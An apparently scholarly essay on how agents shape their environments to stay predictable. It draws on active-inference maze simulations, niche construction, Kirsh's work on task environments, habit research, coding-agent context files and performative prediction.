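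If the agent starts with equal counts for open and closed, seeing a square closed once raises its probability that the square is closed from 50% to 90% when each count is 1/8, to 60% when each is 2, and to 56% when each is 4. In the malleable maze, a square that starts with all its weight on "closed" has an even chance of appearing open the next time after just one visit. In the rigid maze, one visit gives such a square a chance of about 6%, and an even chance takes 16 visits.

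In a maze that does not change at all, the fast learner first heads straight for the target over closed squares, then explores nearby. By its third pass it has found the shortest open route, and from the fourth it follows that route. When the maze can change, the results over 32 passes depend on both sides:

| | Rigid maze | Malleable maze |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | Lowest free energy of the four pairings | Free energy rises sharply at first, then recovers; the agent keeps expecting mild surprise |
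| Slow learner | The agent keeps meeting mild surprise | Free energy falls slowly and steadily as a shortcut opens |

The slow learner did better in the maze it could easily change, but the fast learner did best in the maze it could hardly change. The fast learner's own changes to the malleable maze kept its model out of date, even though every visit made a square more likely to be open, which the agent prefers. These results complicate the control view, since a simple version of it implies that an agent should do better in a world it can easily change.

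The slow learner gains by persisting with its first route. It heads directly for the target, finds closed squares, and tries the same way again because it isn't yet convinced that the route is closed. In the malleable maze, these repeated attempts open the route before the agent has seen enough to give it up. In a fixed maze, the attempts change nothing, so the agent eventually accepts that the direct route is closed, tries a parallel one, finds that closed too, and stays put.

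The fast learner looks at a closed square once and never checks it again. After four passes, it took the same route through the malleable maze as through the rigid one, and it missed a better path that its own steps had opened. Elsewhere in the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues say this agent quickly carves out a shortcut, but with more uncertainty, and they don't reconcile the two descriptions.

### Where the maze gets its direction

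The agent prefers open squares, and the rule for the maze makes squares open up wherever it goes. Bruineberg and colleagues built this helpful effect into the rule, so the simulation can't be evidence that an agent's side effects tend to help it. If each visit had instead added one to the count for "closed", as when heavy use turns a path to mud, the same agent would have ruined its own route. Its drive to lower free energy explains why it walks towards the target, but not why walking opens the squares.

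The maze study tested whether paths would emerge without planning, so its agent had no model of its own effect on the maze. Paths did emerge. With such a model, the agent would have planned the best route and carved it deliberately. That version would have been at least as informative about whether capable agents make their worlds predictable, because an agent that foresees a path turning to mud can walk somewhere else.

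Bruineberg and colleagues also plotted the agent's beliefs and the state of the maze as paths through a shared space. The paths always end at the same point because each is measured as a deviation from its own final position. Their meeting therefore doesn't show that agent and world converge, but the routes they take are informative. When the agent and the maze both changed easily, both moved a long way and ended up moving in the same direction. When the maze was rigid, the fast learner did nearly all the moving. The slow learner and its maze never came to move in the same direction.

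The evidence about rates is more useful than the evidence about direction. Four pairings show that malleability can help one agent and hinder another, but they are too few to locate the boundary between the two outcomes. Whether the loop between an agent and its environment settles depends on how strongly each responds to the other. Lower surprise also required more computation. The simulated agents took longer to choose their moves as they gained experience, because more precise models take more computation to update. Bruineberg and colleagues call these observations about computation anecdotal.

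### An environment that "learns"

A more general theory extends beyond the maze to any environment, which it treats as if it were another learner. *A variational approach to niche construction* (Constant, Ramstead and colleagues, 2018) starts from the Markov blanket, the set of states through which all influence between an agent and its surroundings passes. Sensory states carry the world's influence to the agent, and active states carry the agent's influence to the world. Swapping these labels leaves the mathematics unchanged. The agent's actions then become what the environment "senses", and the equations for an agent that infers the state of its world also describe a world that infers the state of its agent.

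The modeller has some choice about where to draw the Markov blanket. Murray-Smith and colleagues ask where it should go when a skilled craftsman uses specialised tools, and discuss proposals that extend the agent's boundary to include the tools. If the cook's jars count as part of the cook, arranging them is closer to learning than to environment-shaping.

Constant and colleagues then state a lemma. If the internal states of the agent and the states of its environment are in generalised synchrony, so that each state of one goes with a particular state of the other, then both have minimised their free energy. They call their proof heuristic. It covers the special case in which the two sides mirror each other exactly, and extends to other cases only informally. The lemma implies that an agent in synchrony with its environment has low free energy, but it does not imply that an agent which starts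 changing its environment will ever reach synchrony.

One example of synchrony is a duet between two simulated songbirds, in which each bird is the other's environment. The birds have the same model of how song works but start with different expectations. Each sings for two seconds and then listens. Their expectations synchronize if they can hear each other. Otherwise their songs drift apart, because the song's chaotic dynamics amplify small differences. In another run, one bird had more precise beliefs about a slowly changing feature of the song, and the less certain bird learned from the other.

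The songbirds' duet suggests which agent adapts to the other. Bruineberg and colleagues make a similar conjecture about groups, where an agent that stubbornly persists in its behaviour may force more flexible agents to adjust to it. The stubborn agent's world then becomes predictable because its neighbours have learned to accommodate it. Niches often contain other agents, and *Variational ecology and the physics of sentient systems* describes an agent's niche as made up partly of others who are learning about that agent. But the two birds synchronise so neatly because they began with the same model, and hardly any physical environment begins with a copy of its inhabitant's model.

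Constant, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Extended active inference*, apply the same reversal to thinking. They write a free energy for the niche:

$$F(a,\eta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q_\eta(\mu)\,\|\,p(\mu\mid a)\right] - \ln p(a)$$

Here $a$ is the organism's action, $\mu$ its internal state and $\eta$ the state of the niche. The last term is the surprisal of the action, as if the niche were the observer. Their example is the desire path, a track that pedestrians wear by cutting across the grass. When a park has several faint tracks, none reliably shows the way to the café. As people find that one track gets them there, they use it more, and it deepens until a newcomer can follow it. The layout of the park now reflects what its users expect, and a stranger can guess fairly well where they will walk.

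Constant and colleagues call the symmetry between niche and inhabitants an assumption that lets them write the model, and they use it as an analogy for studying how niches change. They do not claim that the park has beliefs. Bruineberg and colleagues also state that their maze only reacts to the agent and does not try to lure it anywhere. These caveats limit what follows from the mathematics. Constant and colleagues write that a niche and its inhabitants inevitably become predictable to each other, because each learns about the other to reduce their joint surprise. That may be inevitable inside the model, which assumes that the niche minimises free energy, but a flood plain shows no sign of doing so.

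### Why the changes might be helpful, and when they might not

In the 2018 paper, Constant and colleagues also argue that the changes an organism makes to its environment should tend to suit it. Its actions come from its expectations, so their effects should match those expectations, on average and over time. This is their reply to critics who say that niche construction is not systematic, because constructed environments sometimes raise reproductive success and sometimes lower it.

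The argument is plausible for the effects that an organism acts to bring about, but much weaker for side effects. A woman who cuts across the park each morning expects to reach the café, and she does, but her expectation doesn't prevent the bare soil on her path from washing into a drain and flooding the street. Constant and colleagues admit that their approach has so far dealt only with positive feedbacks, and that much work remains to show that it is valid. They also speculate that surroundings that draw too much of an organism's attention could become harmful, because the two need to remain able to change.

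In 2020, Constant and colleagues defined the niche they were studying to exclude products that harm development, giving faeces as their example. This is reasonable for a theory about how surroundings support thinking, but it means the theory can't be used to estimate how often an agent's changes to its surroundings help.

The earlier sum for the unfamiliar share of an agent's situations, $s/(s+r)$, has no term for helpful changes. Suppose that each month the agent's actions also turn a share $c$ of its unfamiliar situations into familiar ones, by altering the situations themselves. The unfamiliar share then settles at

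$$\frac{s}{s+r+c}$$

If $s$ is 5%, $r$ is 20% and $c$ is 15%, an eighth of the agent's situations are unfamiliar. Suppose its influence doubles, and that this doubles helpful and unhelpful changes alike, so that $s$ is 10% and $c$ is 30%. The unfamiliar share rises to a sixth, because learning hasn't sped up to match. If $c$ instead rises to 60% while $s$ rises only to 10%, the share falls to a ninth. So unless a more powerful agent also learns faster, it must get better at steering its effects to keep the unfamiliar share from rising. Active inference gives agents a motive to do this, but they may lack the foresight it requires.

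### What the agent gives up

Even helpful changes can make an agent dependent on its environment. Constant and colleagues distinguish between offloading a task, as when someone sticks a note on the front door to remember to buy milk, and uploading it, when the niche takes over a whole function for everyone who lives there. Most people, for instance, now rely on their phones to store phone numbers. Uploading lets an agent manage with a simpler model because it has fewer possibilities to track, but the simpler model works only while the niche still performs that function.

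Constant and colleagues use the common earthworm as their biological example. Its kidneys are much like those of its freshwater relatives, which need to remove excess water from the body, even though losing water is a liability on dry land. This is plausibly because generations of earthworms have kept the soil moist, which reduced the selection pressure on them to conserve water. Constant and colleagues speculate that the burrows also reduce the computation a worm has to do, because following them usually leads somewhere wet enough. Nobody has measured an earthworm's free energy, so the active inference account of this history is an untested interpretation.

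The same thing can happen within one person's life. Constant and colleagues imagine a commuter who wears a path across the grass by taking a shortcut, which saves her enough time to stop for an espresso. She gets used to this and stops buying coffee for her kitchen. Her mornings are now simple and regular, and her behaviour is more stable than before, but it also depends on a path that somebody else could fence off.

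Researchers disagree about how much of this the theory explains. Fabry (2021), in *Limiting the explanatory scope of extended active inference*, separates three processes that the theory's supporters tend to treat together. In selective niche construction, organisms change the selection pressures on later generations. In developmental niche construction, they change the conditions in which organisms grow and learn. In organism-niche coordination, organisms and their surroundings adjust to each other. Fabry argues that these processes have different causal patterns, and that extended active inference can shed light on coordination but does not adequately capture the other two.

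The grid simulation fits that verdict fairly well. Its agent has no offspring, undergoes no selection, and develops only by learning which squares are open. If Fabry is right, a result about two sides adjusting to each other over 32 passes shouldn't be applied to the evolution of earthworms just because the same equation can describe both.

### Surprise minimisation in video games

All the simulations so far come from people working within the theory. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) tested a related idea in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. The reward at each step was $\log p(s)$, the negative of the new state's surprisal, under a simple model fitted to the states the learner had already met in that episode. Without any reward for playing well, the learner reached near-perfect play in Tetris, where uncleared blocks pile up in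 new patterns. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling. Learners rewarded for novelty got worse at Tetris and Doom. In a haunted house with pursuers, the *SMiRL* learner accepted more surprise early on to reach a safe room, though it needed an extra reward for exploring to find the way. Tetris is the clearest case of environment-shaping among these, because the blocks stay where the player puts them, whereas dodging a fireball makes no lasting change. The paper also shows a robot building a shelter against the weather, but only in a cartoon.

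All these worlds become disorderly if the agent does nothing. In a static world, the learner can make its surroundings familiar by hardly acting, and Berseth and colleagues expected it to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason. This is the dark room problem again, and the usual reply, that the agent has a fixed preference for other states, isn't available because this learner takes its expectations from its recent history. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), a learner that set prices in a simulated energy market produced more consistent energy use when its usual reward included a small bonus for low surprise. These results support the claim that an agent seeking familiar states can learn to impose order on a disorderly world. They are weaker evidence about capable agents in general, because the designers rewarded these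 agents for reaching familiar states. An agent with a different reward has reason to keep its surroundings orderly only if disorder makes that reward harder to earn.

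## How people and machines arrange their surroundings to suit their routines

Disorder makes most human tasks harder, so people have a reason to keep their surroundings orderly even if they don't mind surprises. Kirsh (1996), in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, starts from the idea that a creature can improve its fit with the world by adapting itself, moving elsewhere, or adapting the environment. Adapting the environment is valuable because no single set of abilities suits every task. An animal built for speed on flat ground will probably be clumsy on rocks, but if it can make a path through them, it can use its speed there too.

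Models of individual behaviour often leave out the individual's ability to change its surroundings. Economists assume that one firm can't change the price of its raw materials, and students of animal behaviour assume that one predator can't noticeably change the supply of prey. Kirsh argues that individuals do change the conditions of their own tasks, often quickly and in ways specific to one animal or person.

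### A task as a graph

Kirsh represents a task as a directed graph, in which points are states and arrows are actions that lead from one state to another. Following Simon, he says a well-defined task has a starting state, a test for success, a limited set of actions in each state, a rule that gives the result of each action, and a measure of effort, such as steps, time or energy. An attempt at the task is a path through the graph, and it succeeds if it ends in a state that passes the test.

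A cook wants salt in a shared kitchen where her flatmates are equally likely to have left it in any of three closed cupboards. There are three possible starting states, one for each cupboard. Opening the right cupboard takes her to the goal, and opening a wrong one takes her to a state with one fewer cupboard to try. She is equally likely to need one, two or three openings, so she needs two on average.

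She then gets everyone to agree to keep the salt in the cupboard nearest the stove. This removes two of the three starting states and every path from them, leaving one state with a single arrow to the goal. The cook is no better at searching than before. The agreement saves her from opening one cupboard on average, so it is worth keeping if putting the jar back there takes the household less effort than that.

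This small change makes her predictable in all three senses. Learning the salt's location used to have a surprisal of 1.10, and now has none as long as everyone keeps to the agreement. She makes the same movement every evening. A visitor who has watched her fetch the salt once knows where she will go next time.

Opening a cupboard moves the cook to another point in the graph, while the agreement changes the graph itself. Kirsh's theory depends on this distinction, which he admits can be hard to apply. He treats a task environment as a theoretical construct that researchers should judge by how well it explains behaviour. He counts an action as part of a task if it affects performance, isn't as general as breathing, and would also make a difference for other creatures doing the same task. If only one particular cat hunts better when it twitches its whiskers, the twitch isn't part of hunting.

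A change that helps with one task can harm another. Chimpanzees leave good nut-cracking stones in places they often use, which saves them from searching for new ones, but Kirsh points out that the stones might give predators a cue. He therefore counts a change as an overall improvement only if it does no harm to other tasks or its benefits outweigh the harm. The agreement about the salt might fail this test if steam from the stove hardened the salt into a lump.

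### Changes that remove choices and changes that add them

Kirsh describes several ways of redrawing the graph, and they don't all have the same effect on predictability. One, which he calls "Just Say No", is to refuse hard cases. A beaver may reject a stream too difficult to dam and look for an easier one. Chess players prefer opponents of about their own rank, so novices hardly ever face the positions that experts face, even though the rules allow both to reach them.

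Refusing hard cases does not physically change the surroundings, so it is not strictly environment-shaping, but it narrows the range of situations an agent meets in much the same way. It can also prevent the agent from learning. Kirsh sets this problem aside by assuming that the creature has finished learning, which is reasonable for an old beaver but not for a chess novice who hopes to improve.

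Tools, by contrast, tend to widen the range of possible actions. New Caledonian crows make hooks from live twigs and probes from the barbed leaves of the screw pine, which let them catch insects in holes they often couldn't search otherwise. A tool shortens some paths through the graph of possible states, but it also adds new states and actions. A chimpanzee with a rock for a hammer can distinguish nuts it can crack without the rock, nuts it can crack only with it, and nuts it can't crack at all. Kirsh notes that this makes further tasks possible, such as sorting the nuts and looking after the tools.

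An observer who had learned the routine of chimpanzees without hammers would have to learn a new one once they had hammers. If capable agents mostly use their influence to get more tools, they could become harder to predict even as they gain control over their surroundings. The graph alone doesn't show whether they will prefer changes that remove choices or add them. That depends on what they want and which changes are easy to make.

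Gathering information before acting changes the expected cost of getting from one state to another, so Kirsh treats it as changing the graph even if the surroundings stay the same. He imagines a lion that can attack a herd at once, with an expected payoff of 4.5, or first climb a hill to see how the herd is arranged, which raises the expected payoff to 5. The climb is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.5 off that payoff.

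His other example is his own drive home. When he is in a hurry he normally takes the highway, but at rush hour a jam often forms where another highway joins it. A small detour lets him see the junction before choosing between the highway and the coast road. He is then less likely to meet an unexpected jam, but his route varies more from day to day, and predicting it requires knowing about the traffic as well as whether he is in a hurry.

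### Jigs

In a workshop, a jig is a device that stabilizes a process by limiting how something can move. A vice is a jig, and so are the slides that make a drawer run straight. *The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) extends the word to anything people arrange to limit what they or others will do. A physical jig, such as a wedge under a door, makes some actions impossible. An informational jig leaves every action possible but changes which ones a person notices or considers. A roll of film left by the front door as a reminder to have it developed is an informational jig. Informational jigs can also remove cues, as when some dieters keep tempting food out of the fridge so that they won't see it when they open the door.

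Jigs affect predictability because they let people keep acting on habit. Kirsh draws on work by Rasmussen and others, who distinguish automatic skill, quick rules for fixing small problems, and conscious deliberation. Someone making tea at home fills the kettle and finds the milk without thinking. If the spoon is dirty, she wipes it or takes another, still without much thought. She deliberates only when no familiar fix applies.

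Experts can avoid that point by learning to handle more kinds of case or by making their surroundings less variable. Kirsh's evidence for the second comes largely from watching them, including on videos of them cooking, assembling things and packing. One woman was preparing a salad on a large oval platter she had never used before. She wanted to spread tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around the edge without running out of any early. She laid the slices out in straight rows, one for each vegetable, and watched the length of the rows as she worked, rather than counting the slices and measuring the platter. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so the rows let her see how much of each vegetable remained.

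The platter was new to her, but the arrangement turned an unfamiliar problem into one she could solve by eye. An agent can therefore deal with a new situation without using habits that don't fit it, if it can first convert the situation into a familiar one. The mismatch view doesn't obviously account for this step. The step worked here because vegetables stay where a cook puts them and a mistake with the slices would have done little harm.

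Some arrangements leave the graph of a task unchanged and change only the mental work. Kirsh illustrates this with a game in which two players take turns picking numbered cards, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the players lay the cards out as a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes noughts and crosses. Every move and outcome is the same, but a player can now see a winning set at a glance instead of doing sums. Kirsh says such a layout has more "cognitive congeniality".

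Kirsh reports that when people counted 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing to them, they got the total wrong more than half the time. The error rate fell to about 35% when they could point and about 20% when they could move the coins. In a pilot study, people who had to find the longest of 20 scattered sticks without pointing at or touching them took over 55% longer and made more than three times as many errors as people who could handle the sticks freely.

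These experiments measured accuracy and speed, but the coin results also show how well an observer could predict people's answers. An observer who knows the true total and predicts that each person will report it would be right less than half the time when people can't touch or point, and about 80% of the time when they can move the coins. This doesn't help an observer who doesn't know the total. The accurate counters might even be harder to predict for someone guessing the order in which the coins will move, because they have more ways to do the task.

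### A puzzle turned the right way up

Kirsh observed an 18-month-old girl change her surroundings rather than her routine. She had twice assembled a wooden puzzle and seemed to have memorized where the pieces went. Kirsh then gave it to her upside down. She tried to put the little bird in the lower left, where it had gone before, and next in the middle of the bottom row, before finding the correct slot at the upper right. Then she turned the whole board round and quickly put the remaining pieces in their usual places.

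Kirsh interprets this as the child making the world fit her mental model instead of adapting her model to an upside-down puzzle. Active inference describes the same choice in terms of free energy. But this is one child on one occasion, and she might have turned the board for some other reason and then found the puzzle easier. The order of events is still informative, since her habit failed and she did some effortful problem solving before she restored the conditions in which the habit worked. Her behaviour became stable again because the board was easy to turn. If it had been fixed to the table, she would have had to learn the new layout.

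Card players often rearrange their hands so that they don't have to remember their plans, even though the order of the cards doesn't affect what they may do. Kirsh found that people who held the same 14 cards in gin rummy sorted them differently, depending on which sets they hoped to complete. He believed he could infer some of these plans from the layouts. For example, one player's arrangement suggested that she had overlooked her four queens. To interpret a layout, he had to guess what it meant to the player or ask her.

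Sorting the cards can therefore make a player easier to predict, but only for someone who sees her hand and, as with the unlabelled spice jars, knows how they are arranged. It doesn't help an opponent who can't see her cards.

### Regularities that agents make and maintain

Computer scientists developed a similar idea in machine learning. Researchers usually assume that the environment is stable enough for learning to be useful. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, accepts this for most domains but argues that people have imposed much of the seemingly natural regularity themselves to make learning and planning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, extend this idea to artificial agents, arguing that an agent that works in one environment for a long time can create and maintain regularities there instead of relying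 only on those it finds.

The later paper *The stabilization of environments* (Hammond, Converse and Grass, 1995) illustrates the proposal with FixPoint, a program that improved its performance over time by stabilizing its surroundings. One program in a world that researchers chose for it can show that the strategy works, but not how often it would work elsewhere.

Stable locations are the easiest kind of stability to see. Kirsh gives the example of crockery and cutlery. People setting a table don't search the whole kitchen for forks, because forks are kept in a drawer. A plan that relies on finding them there will fail if nobody puts them back. Kirsh adds that agents also need things at the right time and in a useful form. Squirrels, for example, store nuts in autumn because nuts are hard to find under snow.

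Hammond's group studied stabilization over long periods. Kirsh describes a short-order cook who stabilizes her kitchen over both long and short periods. She keeps it stocked with what she regularly needs. When someone orders an omelette, she sets out the eggs, mushrooms and bread before she starts. Once several orders are under way, she groups the ingredients by order and leaves a knife beside whatever she will cut next, which seems to mark her place in the plan. A visitor who came in then could make a fair guess about her next action, more easily than if she had kept the plan in her head.

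Kirsh also explains why maintenance should make habits more reliable, and his reasoning is similar to that behind the mismatch view. An expert has practised on many cases but never on all of them. Some new cases will look just like familiar ones, so the expert will treat them the same way, possibly with bad results. Kirsh argues that maintenance makes such cases rarer. Agents often do this maintenance by cleaning up after themselves, since many of the awkward states they face are side effects of their own actions. Cats bury their droppings, and squirrels clear rotting vegetation from their burrows.

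In the earlier calculation of the unfamiliar share of an agent's situations, maintenance lowers $s$, the rate at which familiar situations become unfamiliar. Leaving helpful changes aside, halving $s$ from 5% to 2.5% while the learning rate $r$ stays at 20% cuts the share from a fifth to a ninth. But an agent that rarely meets anything new may also get worse at learning. If $r$ falls to 10%, the share returns to a fifth, and the agent's only gain is that its situations change more slowly.

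Maintenance also has to continue. Kirsh expects the changes a creature makes to its environment to fade gradually after it dies, and they can fade sooner if the creature is too busy to maintain them. He recommends doing maintenance in spare time, when it interferes least with other tasks, and doing more of it when the next chance is uncertain. This advice is sound, but a creature that follows it will tend to neglect maintenance during a crisis, when an unexpected problem is likely to do more harm.

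People who rely on an arrangement are less surprised on average, but a lapse surprises them more. Suppose the flatmates put the salt in one of the other two cupboards on one evening in twenty. The cook now opens 1.075 cupboards on average, still far fewer than the two she opened before the arrangement. But on a bad evening she finds the salt in a cupboard she gave only a 2.5% chance, a surprisal of 3.69. Under the old disorder, her surprisal never exceeded 1.10.

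### Does the notebook count as part of the mind?

Kirsh describes people who sort sticks into piles as running a procedure partly in their heads and partly in the world. Some philosophers go further and count the part in the world as part of the mind. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, makes the best-known argument for this view. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook and checks it for the address of a museum he wants to visit. They argue that if the notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for other people, its contents are among his beliefs.

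Their argument works only if the notebook is reliable, meaning that Otto has it whenever he needs it and trusts what it contains without checking. So the theory of extended cognition predicts stable behaviour only when the outside resource is about as dependable as memory. In those cases, behaviour should be about as stable as it would be with a good memory.

Kim Sterelny's *Minds: Extended or Scaffolded?* (2010) treats cases like Otto's as extreme examples of scaffolding, which is much more common. A scaffold is a feature of the environment that agents make or maintain and that helps them do a task better. Otto's notebook is a scaffold that he has fitted closely to himself. Most scaffolds, such as maps, number systems and well-organized workshops, serve many people, and earlier generations built many of them. On this account, much of the stability in a person's behaviour comes from arrangements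 that the person neither made nor controls.

The two theories disagree about where the mind stops, but this makes less difference to forecasting than one might expect. Reading Otto's notebook helps predict where he will go tomorrow, whether the notebook is part of his mind or merely something he uses. Who can change the notebook matters more, because a thief who takes it, or a friend who writes a false address in it, can change Otto's behaviour at once without persuading him of anything.

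### Habits in a new place

Arranging the surroundings keeps behaviour stable only if the behaviour depends on them. Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt found evidence of this dependence in *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits* (2005), a study of students who transferred to a new university. The students' habits of exercising, reading newspapers and watching television survived the move only when aspects of the setting stayed the same. For example, students who had read the paper with other people tended to keep the habit if they still read it with others.

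When the setting changed, some of the students began to act on their current intentions instead of their habits. Before the move, an observer could predict what a student with a strong habit would do from what she had done last month. Afterward, her past behavior might be a poor guide, and asking about her plans might work better.

Stable behaviour does not always benefit the person. For *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wood and colleagues gave people either fresh or stale popcorn. In a cinema, among people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there, those given stale popcorn ate as much as those given fresh. Their hunger and how much they liked the popcorn made little difference. In a meeting room, which lacked the usual cues, habit no longer made them eat regardless of freshness. People with weaker habits ate according to how much they liked the popcorn, even in the cinema.

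A second experiment kept the same cinema but changed which hand people ate with. People ate out of habit only when they used their dominant hand. A habit can therefore depend on a small physical detail as well as on the whole setting, and an agent that reorganizes its surroundings may break habits it had not considered.

An observer in the cinema could have predicted quite well how much the habitual eaters would eat without knowing whether the popcorn was any good. Their behaviour was easier to predict because it no longer responded to the popcorn's quality, which should have mattered. A well-maintained environment can have the same effect, because it preserves the cues for a habit even when the habit no longer serves its purpose.

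The two studies are good evidence that familiar settings sustain familiar behaviour, but neither tested environment-shaping directly. Researchers chose the cinema and the meeting room in one, and the students in the other faced many changes at once when they moved. The studies don't show how often people arrange their own settings to keep a habit, or whether the habits they keep are the useful ones.

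### When someone else arranges the surroundings

Most of the examples so far end well, with the cook finishing her salad and the child completing her puzzle. Jesper Aagaard objects to this pattern in *4E Cognition and the Dogma of Harmony* (2021). He argues that theories of thinking as embodied, embedded, enacted and extended (the "4E" of the title) too readily assume a harmonious relationship between people and their surroundings, particularly technology.

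The charge is fair about the choice of examples but less fair about the theory of task environments. Kirsh says that a change can help with one task and harm another, and the coin and stick experiments don't depend on any assumption about harmony. But people who find their surroundings easy to use may not have arranged them, and whoever did may have wanted something else.

Kirsh's paper gives the example of supermarket managers, who put large displays at the ends of aisles, hang up flashy signs and give some brands more shelf space. Shoppers can still buy anything in the shop, so these are informational jigs, and Kirsh lists them alongside the ones people make for themselves. But they are quite different for predicting behavior, because the manager uses shoppers' habits to bring about purchases that the manager prefers.

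Timms and Spurrett call such arrangements hostile in *Hostile Scaffolding* (2023). A hostile scaffold relies on the same abilities that let people benefit from helpful ones, but it undermines or exploits the user and serves someone else's interests. Their examples include the design of electronic gambling machines.

A gambler can be predictable in every sense while someone else controls her surroundings. She plays a familiar machine and does much the same thing every night, and the casino can estimate fairly well how much its regular customers will lose over a month. Her routine is predictable even though the result of her next spin is uncertain. The control view attributes stable behaviour to the agent's power over its surroundings, but the gambler's behaviour is stable without that power.

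Stable habits in orderly surroundings are weak evidence that an agent controls those surroundings. An observer would also need to know who can change the arrangement, and whether the agent would change it if it could. A regular shopper, for example, could make a list, an informational jig of her own, and walk past the store manager's displays. Anyone who had seen the list could then predict her more easily, but the manager would find it harder.

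### Instruction files for coding agents

Programmers now arrange the surroundings of artificial agents in a similar way. A coding agent is a system built on a language model that carries out software tasks with little supervision. Many projects contain a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of a session. It might explain how the project is organized, which commands run the tests and which conventions to follow. Programmers write some of these files, and agents write others for later sessions. In Kirsh's terms, the file is an informational jig because it directs the agent's attention without preventing any action.

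An agent that writes its own file does something close to what Hammond and Converse proposed. It leaves a regularity in its environment to make later work easier. Developers of models and agents recommend the practice, so one might expect it to help.

The evidence that context files improve coding agents' performance is weak so far. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on two collections of tasks from real software projects, one of them the widely used SWE-bench, using context files written by developers and others generated by language models. The files did not significantly improve performance. But records of the tests showed that the agents followed the files' instructions well, which led them to test and explore more thoroughly.

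The files therefore changed behaviour without making success significantly more likely. Someone who has read the file can often predict that the agent will run certain tests or follow a certain convention, but the file is little help in predicting whether the agent will fix the bug.

The files might still save time. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) discusses an earlier study that reported efficiency gains, measured by running time and the amount of text processed, for agents from OpenAI's Codex family. It objects that the study did not control for how the context reached the agent. An agent may receive the whole file at the start, or it may get only a hint and look up pages when it needs them. To separate these conditions, the 2026 paper removes the original file from the project in every case, so that the agent sees only the context the experimenters supply.

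Both papers examine whether an agent does better with a fixed file, not what happens when an agent keeps revising its own instructions over months of work. Such a file could improve as the agent corrects it. It could also preserve an early mistake, since an agent that follows instructions faithfully will follow the wrong ones too. If a programmer renames the test command and nobody updates the file, the agent will begin its next session with the old command, much as the cook would reach for the salt where it used to be.

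## When the loop between agent and environment settles

A coding agent that keeps revising its own instruction file is in a loop, because the file affects its work and its work affects what it writes in the file next. The loop may settle on a file that needs no more changes, or the file may keep changing for as long as the agent works. These two outcomes correspond roughly to the control view and the mismatch view, and in a simple setting a formal condition separates them.

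### Refitting a model to data it has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies "performative" predictions, which affect what they predict. In its example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then fits its next model to data that include such loans. The new model leads to different interest rates, which change the data again.

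Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters, $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss on an observation $z$. Each refit picks the model that would have done best on the data its predecessor produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model. Whether repeated refitting reaches one depends on three numbers. The first, $\varepsilon$, is the feedback strength, the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. (The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to shift and how far.) The second, $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The third, $\gamma$, is the least curvature the loss has anywhere, so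 a large $\gamma$ means a sharply defined best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

If the model changes by one unit, the data change by at most $\varepsilon$. The slope of the loss then changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon$, which moves the best model by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. If that ratio is below 1, each refit brings the model closer to the stable one.

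Suppose an agent predicts a quantity that equals $10 + e\theta$, where $\theta$ is its current prediction, and its loss is half the squared error. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are then 1, so the condition is that $e$ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from a prediction of 0, each refit gives:

| $e$ | Successive predictions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Settles on 20 |
| −0.5 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Settles on about 6.67 |
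| −1 | 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |
| −1.2 | 10, −2, 12.4, −4.88 | Swings ever more widely around 4.55 |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.68 | Grows without limit |

When $e$ is −1.2, the stable point is a prediction of about 4.55. The agent could keep that prediction for ever because it would be exactly right, but refitting from any other prediction moves the agent further away from it. Even when the loop does settle, it can do so slowly. Closing 99% of the gap takes 7 refits when $e$ is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.95, so someone who watched for 20 rounds could easily mistake a slow loop for one that never settles.

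The curvature and smoothness conditions matter too. Refitting is not guaranteed to converge if any one of the three assumptions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). Perdomo and colleagues give an example with no curvature, in which the best model is always at one end of its range or the other and refitting jumps between the ends for ever, however weak the feedback. A navigation app that sent every driver down whichever road was slightly faster yesterday would switch between roads in much the same way.

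The theorem is seriously limited as a guide to environment-shaping because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone uses it. If the bank went back to its old model, the old data would come back. But environment-shaping consists of lasting changes, and an agent that has felled a forest can't restore it by returning to its old habits. Later work covers data that depend on the whole history of models, usually with similar limits on feedback strength.

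### Slower relearning and longer memory

The condition concerns an agent that discards its old model completely at every refit. Suppose instead that it moves only a fraction $k$ of the way towards the new best prediction. In the example, each round then multiplies its distance from the stable point by

$$1 - k(1-e)$$

With $e$ at −1.2 and $k$ at one half, this factor is −0.1, and the predictions run 0, 5, 4.5, 4.55. This slower agent settles in three rounds in the same world where the agent that learned at full speed never settled. The slow learner in the simulated maze had a similar advantage when its surroundings changed easily.

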